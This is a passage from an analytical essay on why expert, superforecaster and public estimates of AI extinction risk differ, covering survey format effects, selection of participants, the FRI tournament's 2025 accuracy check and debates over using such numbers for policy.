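If asking for odds instead of percentages changes only the public's estimates, the order reverses. The public's estimate goes from five times the superforecasters' to more than 100,000 times lower. Anyone who concluded from the percentages that the public exaggerates the danger would have to conclude from the odds that the public greatly underestimates it.

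In the last column, experts and superforecasters shift by different amounts. "Half as far" comes from the ratio between Slovic and Monahan's clinicians and students, and "a quarter" is invented. With these numbers, the experts end up *less* worried than the superforecasters.

If both groups answered in odds, the public's estimate would stay above the superforecasters' only if superforecasters were at least 88% as susceptible as the public. That seems unlikely for people who work with probabilities so often, so the public would probably have the lower estimate. The domain experts' estimate would also drop below the superforecasters' if the experts' susceptibility were more than about 0.16 higher. That is a small difference, and nobody has measured how susceptibility differs between these two groups.

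Agreement between groups can also be an artifact. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when he saw the public's percentages, which fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, he wondered whether FRI had learned anything by asking the other two groups. But the public gave very different answers when asked for odds, which makes the similarity look more like a coincidence. People who have never thought about extinction and people who have studied it for years can both write "2%", even though that number is extremely unstable for at least one of the groups.

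### Percentage points and ratios

If the survey effect multiplies every group's estimate by the same factor as the public's, the ratio between expert and superforecaster estimates stays at eight to one. The difference between them shrinks from 2.6 percentage points to about 0.000004, so the gap would seem to disappear if it were reported only in percentage points.

Fifty-fifty answers do the opposite, because they add roughly the same amount to every group's mean. Suppose the people who have an opinion average 3% in one group and 0.38% in another, and 10% of each group answer 50% because they have no idea. The means become 7.7% and 5.3%. The gap in percentage points barely changes, from 2.6 to 2.4, but the ratio drops from 8 to 1.4, so two groups that disagree strongly would appear to have similar views.

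A survey artifact can therefore change the gap a lot in percentage points but little as a ratio, or the reverse. In Karger's view, ratios matter in a cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies the probability of a disaster by its cost, while percentage points matter to someone who wants to bring the risk below a fixed limit such as 5%. In his example of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, the experts' estimate of 12% is above that limit and the superforecasters' 2% is below it.

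### Could the format explain the experts' higher estimates?

Domain experts and superforecasters answered the same questions in the same format, so the format can explain the gap between them only if it affects them differently. If the two groups actually held the same view, asking for percentages would have to inflate the experts' answers eight times as much as the superforecasters'. This is conceivable, given how much further the public's answers moved.

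The XPT medians offer an indirect check.

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control by 2100 | about 0.004% | about 0.004% | 1 |

If experts wrote larger numbers than superforecasters for the same belief, the ratio between their estimates should be about the same in every row. On the AI questions, the ratio rises steeply as the probabilities get smaller, which fits the idea that the two groups use the bottom of the scale differently. But the groups agree in the last row, where the probabilities are also tiny but can be estimated from past impacts. The table therefore rules out a difference in reporting habits that applies to every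 question, but the groups' habits could still differ on questions where they have nothing to calculate from.

Questions whose answers are not close to zero give better evidence, and Rodriguez and Harris's interview with Karger includes several. AI experts saw a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters put it at 2% to 3%. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters expected it in 2060. The experts thought an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters said 2050. Confusion between 1% and 0.001% can't produce a gap of 12 or 14 years. So the two groups really disagree about how much AI will change the world, and people with such different expectations should also disagree about the risk.

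FRI's later project with 22 participants supports the same conclusion. The sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and the worried group put it at 25%, but both thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried). When FRI asked about the next 1,000 years and a broader set of disasters, including the loss of half the world's population together with a large fall in wellbeing, the sceptics said 30% and the worried group said 40%.

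The two questions cover different events, so the estimates aren't directly comparable. But people who wrote 0.1% only because they give low numbers to every frightening possibility would be unlikely to give this one 30%. Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about *when* AI becomes dangerous. This difference over timing also explains why the ratio in the table is largest for 2030.

Debate did little to close these gaps. FRI asked the 22 participants how their estimates would change if various events happened by 2030. The most informative of these events could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. Because everyone answered in percentages, the gap's persistence doesn't rule out a format effect, but the participants' different expectations about growth and timing are much harder to explain that way.

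### Who chose to take part

The groups may also disagree because of how people came to join them. Effective altruism treats human extinction as one of the world's most important problems, and 42% of the XPT's experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

Meetup attendance alone might explain the gap. For the experts' median to be 3%, about 50 in every 100 must put AI extinction above that number. If all 42 who had been to a meetup did so, only eight of the other 58, or 14%, would also have to. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the top quarter of superforecasters in the XPT gave 1% or more. It is quite possible that 14% gave more than 3%, in which case the experts who had never been to a meetup could have the same spread of estimates as superforecasters.

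Recruitment could therefore explain the whole gap, but only if nearly every meetup attendee gave an estimate above 3%. If the link between attendance and worry was weaker, recruitment would explain part of the gap. The 42% covers experts on all subjects, and the share among the 29 AI specialists may have been different. FRI could settle much of this by comparing attendees with non-attendees within each group.

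Such a comparison still wouldn't show which estimates are too high or too low. People may go to meetups because they already worry about AI, or start to worry because they hear good arguments there. Narayanan and Kapoor think selection inflates estimates, because people drawn to AI research tend to already believe that AI can change the world, and because giving a high estimate has become a way to show commitment in some communities.

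Selection could also have lowered the experts' estimates. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried specialists may have been too busy trying to prevent a disaster to spend 50 hours forecasting. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought these risks weren't real and didn't expect to enjoy the questions. If many others declined for the same reasons, the superforecasters' median is too high, and the true gap between superforecasters and experts is wider than eightfold.

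For the AI researchers, the corresponding problem is non-response. AI Impacts invited researchers to its 2023 survey, and about 15% replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate the field's concern. For example, if researchers who would answer 10% or more on the general extinction question were twice as likely to reply as the rest, only 31% of everyone invited would give such an answer, compared with 47% of those who replied. The median would fall to the answer now at the 38th percentile, which is probably between 1% and 5%.

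That would be a serious distortion, but less than a factor of ten. Correcting for who replied would bring the median down to the superforecasters' 0.38% only if worried researchers had been several times more likely to reply than others. With a response rate of 15%, that could have happened, but the fact that few respondents had thought about the subject at length is evidence against it.

### Does thinking about AI risk raise estimates?

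AI Impacts found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, and the XPT's experts had spent far more time on existential risk than its superforecasters. So the gap might exist because the superforecasters hadn't yet considered the problem properly.

If so, their estimates should have risen when the XPT made them consider it, but their median for AI extinction fell slightly. AI was only one of many subjects in that discussion, but the later project concentrated on AI risk, and its participants hardly changed their estimates either. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that even 1,000 hours would have made them agree.

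The link between thought and worry among AI researchers therefore more likely comes from worried people choosing to think about the subject. But the XPT shows only how a few months of argument affect people who already have opinions, not how years of working on AI safety would affect someone who starts with none.

### The 2025 accuracy check

If superforecasters are simply better at forecasting, their lower estimates should count for more. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the XPT's 172 questions and could begin to test whether superforecasters had been more accurate. Four of the 38 concerned AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

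| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Their score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Their score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
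| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more on all four questions. If we multiply the probabilities each group gave to the four outcomes, the experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters'. That ratio greatly overstates the evidence in the experts' favor, because the questions aren't independent. The same progress in language models led to all four results, so someone who underestimated it would have been wrong every time. Together, the four results are worth little more than a single question on which the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

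On climate technology, where the domain experts were different people, experts again expected faster progress than superforecasters, but this time the superforecasters were closer. The results therefore don't show that experts in general are better forecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The simplest explanation for all these results is that specialists expect their own technology to advance quickly, which was correct for AI but not for these climate technologies.

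Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple forecast that nothing would change, or one that current trends would continue. The public did far worse, scoring about as well as an XPT participant at the 3rd percentile. The public's percentages for extinction happen to be close to the experts', but that doesn't make them independent support for the experts' estimates.

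The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. However, it reported that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every extinction risk. This might be a sign of good judgement, but it might only mean that they understood the other participants, most of whom were not very worried.

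Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all of the extinction estimates, but they wrote in 2024 that if we give weight to any of them, it should be the superforecasters', because past research found that specialists forecast worse than trained generalists. The 2025 results weaken this argument considerably, but they don't show that the experts' 3% is the better estimate, because knowing how fast AI will improve is only part of knowing whether it will kill everyone.

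In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters also estimated the extinction risk assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches humans across the board) arrives by 2070. This assumption raised their median from 0.225% to 1%, which is still below the 2% that experts in the survey gave without it. So if superforecasters mainly underestimated the pace of AI, correcting this could close much of the gap, but their estimates would probably still be lower than the experts'.

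### Too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. They call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" because AI extinction has no record of similar cases and no accepted theory from which to derive a probability. They also argue that a legitimate government must give people reasons for restricting their freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, and that an expert guess of 3% doesn't count as a reason.

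Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good track record can't show that the estimates are reliable. They compare a perfect forecaster, who always knows an event's true probability, with one who is just as good but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, they calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts with a logarithmic score, or a trillion with a Brier score, to show that the first is better. It takes so many because only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and the second forecaster scores just slightly worse even on those.

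We can therefore learn little from an ordinary record, but researchers can design a much better test. Suppose both forecasters judge the *same* events, all with true probabilities below 1%. On the logarithmic score, the second forecaster then loses about 0.0025 per event on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the difference becomes clear after roughly a thousand events. FRI's planned simulated worlds would make such a test possible. It would show who handles small probabilities well, though Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that it wouldn't show who understands AI.

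Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Probably the best objection, raised by a reader of their essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they can be confident of that. They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle for ordinary policies, but people who fear an irreversible disaster have an obvious reason to reject it.

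They do support forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results, as their preferred alternative. Both XPT groups also got such forecasts badly wrong, but we can at least discover those errors.

### Noisy but still informative?

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts take a more moderate position. They accept that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting and that a question's wording can change the answers. But they think the guesses of people who know the technology should still be considered, because everyone who makes decisions about AI has to rely on guesses about the future.

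The results on wording give them some support. Different versions of the extinction question moved the researchers' mean by a few percentage points, not from 16% to nearly zero. A constant format effect also matters less for comparisons over time. If asking for percentages inflates researchers' answers by the same factor every year, the factor cancels out and the surveys will still show a real rise in concern.

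A large sample removes only errors that differ from person to person, not an error that the survey format causes in everybody. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about shared biases in general, and they think policymakers should ignore simple surveys of researchers altogether. I think that goes too far, because a survey can show that worry about AI is common among the people who build it, and a government can reasonably want to know that even if the risk estimates themselves mean very little.

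### Using the numbers to find disagreements

Karger values the estimates mainly as a reference point, without claiming that either the experts or the superforecasters are right, or that the truth lies between them. When someone tells a congressional committee that AI risk is "high", listeners can't know whether that means 2% or 40%. With published numbers, people can at least say whether they are more or less worried than a given group, and why. Central banks have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation for decades, and Karger would like to track beliefs about extinction similarly.

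He also suggests that anyone making a decision work it out twice, once with the experts' estimate and once with the superforecasters'. If both lead to the same choice, the disagreement between them doesn't matter for that decision, but if they lead to different choices, the decision-maker has reason to be less confident.

This advice is good, but it works only if the range of estimates includes the truth. Suppose a programme would reduce the risk of AI extinction by a tenth, and we count only the eight billion people alive today. It would save 24 million lives on average at the experts' 3%, and 3 million at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Almost any government would approve it in either case. But at the public's 1 in 30 million, it would save about 27 lives, and would not be worth funding if it were very expensive. For many decisions, the unanswered question about format therefore matters far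 more than the disagreement between experts and superforecasters.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the estimates don't make clear what response to the danger they assume. An astronomer can say how likely an asteroid is to hit Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no similar baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Two people who see the same danger can therefore give very different probabilities if only one of them expects the safety work to succeed. A policymaker who took the lower number to mean that no action is needed would be misunderstanding it.

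Karger suspects that people who disagree about probabilities may still agree about what to do, and the XPT partly supports this. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the extinction risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, although their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of almost ten. After the tournament, FRI asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on these risks, and superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second.
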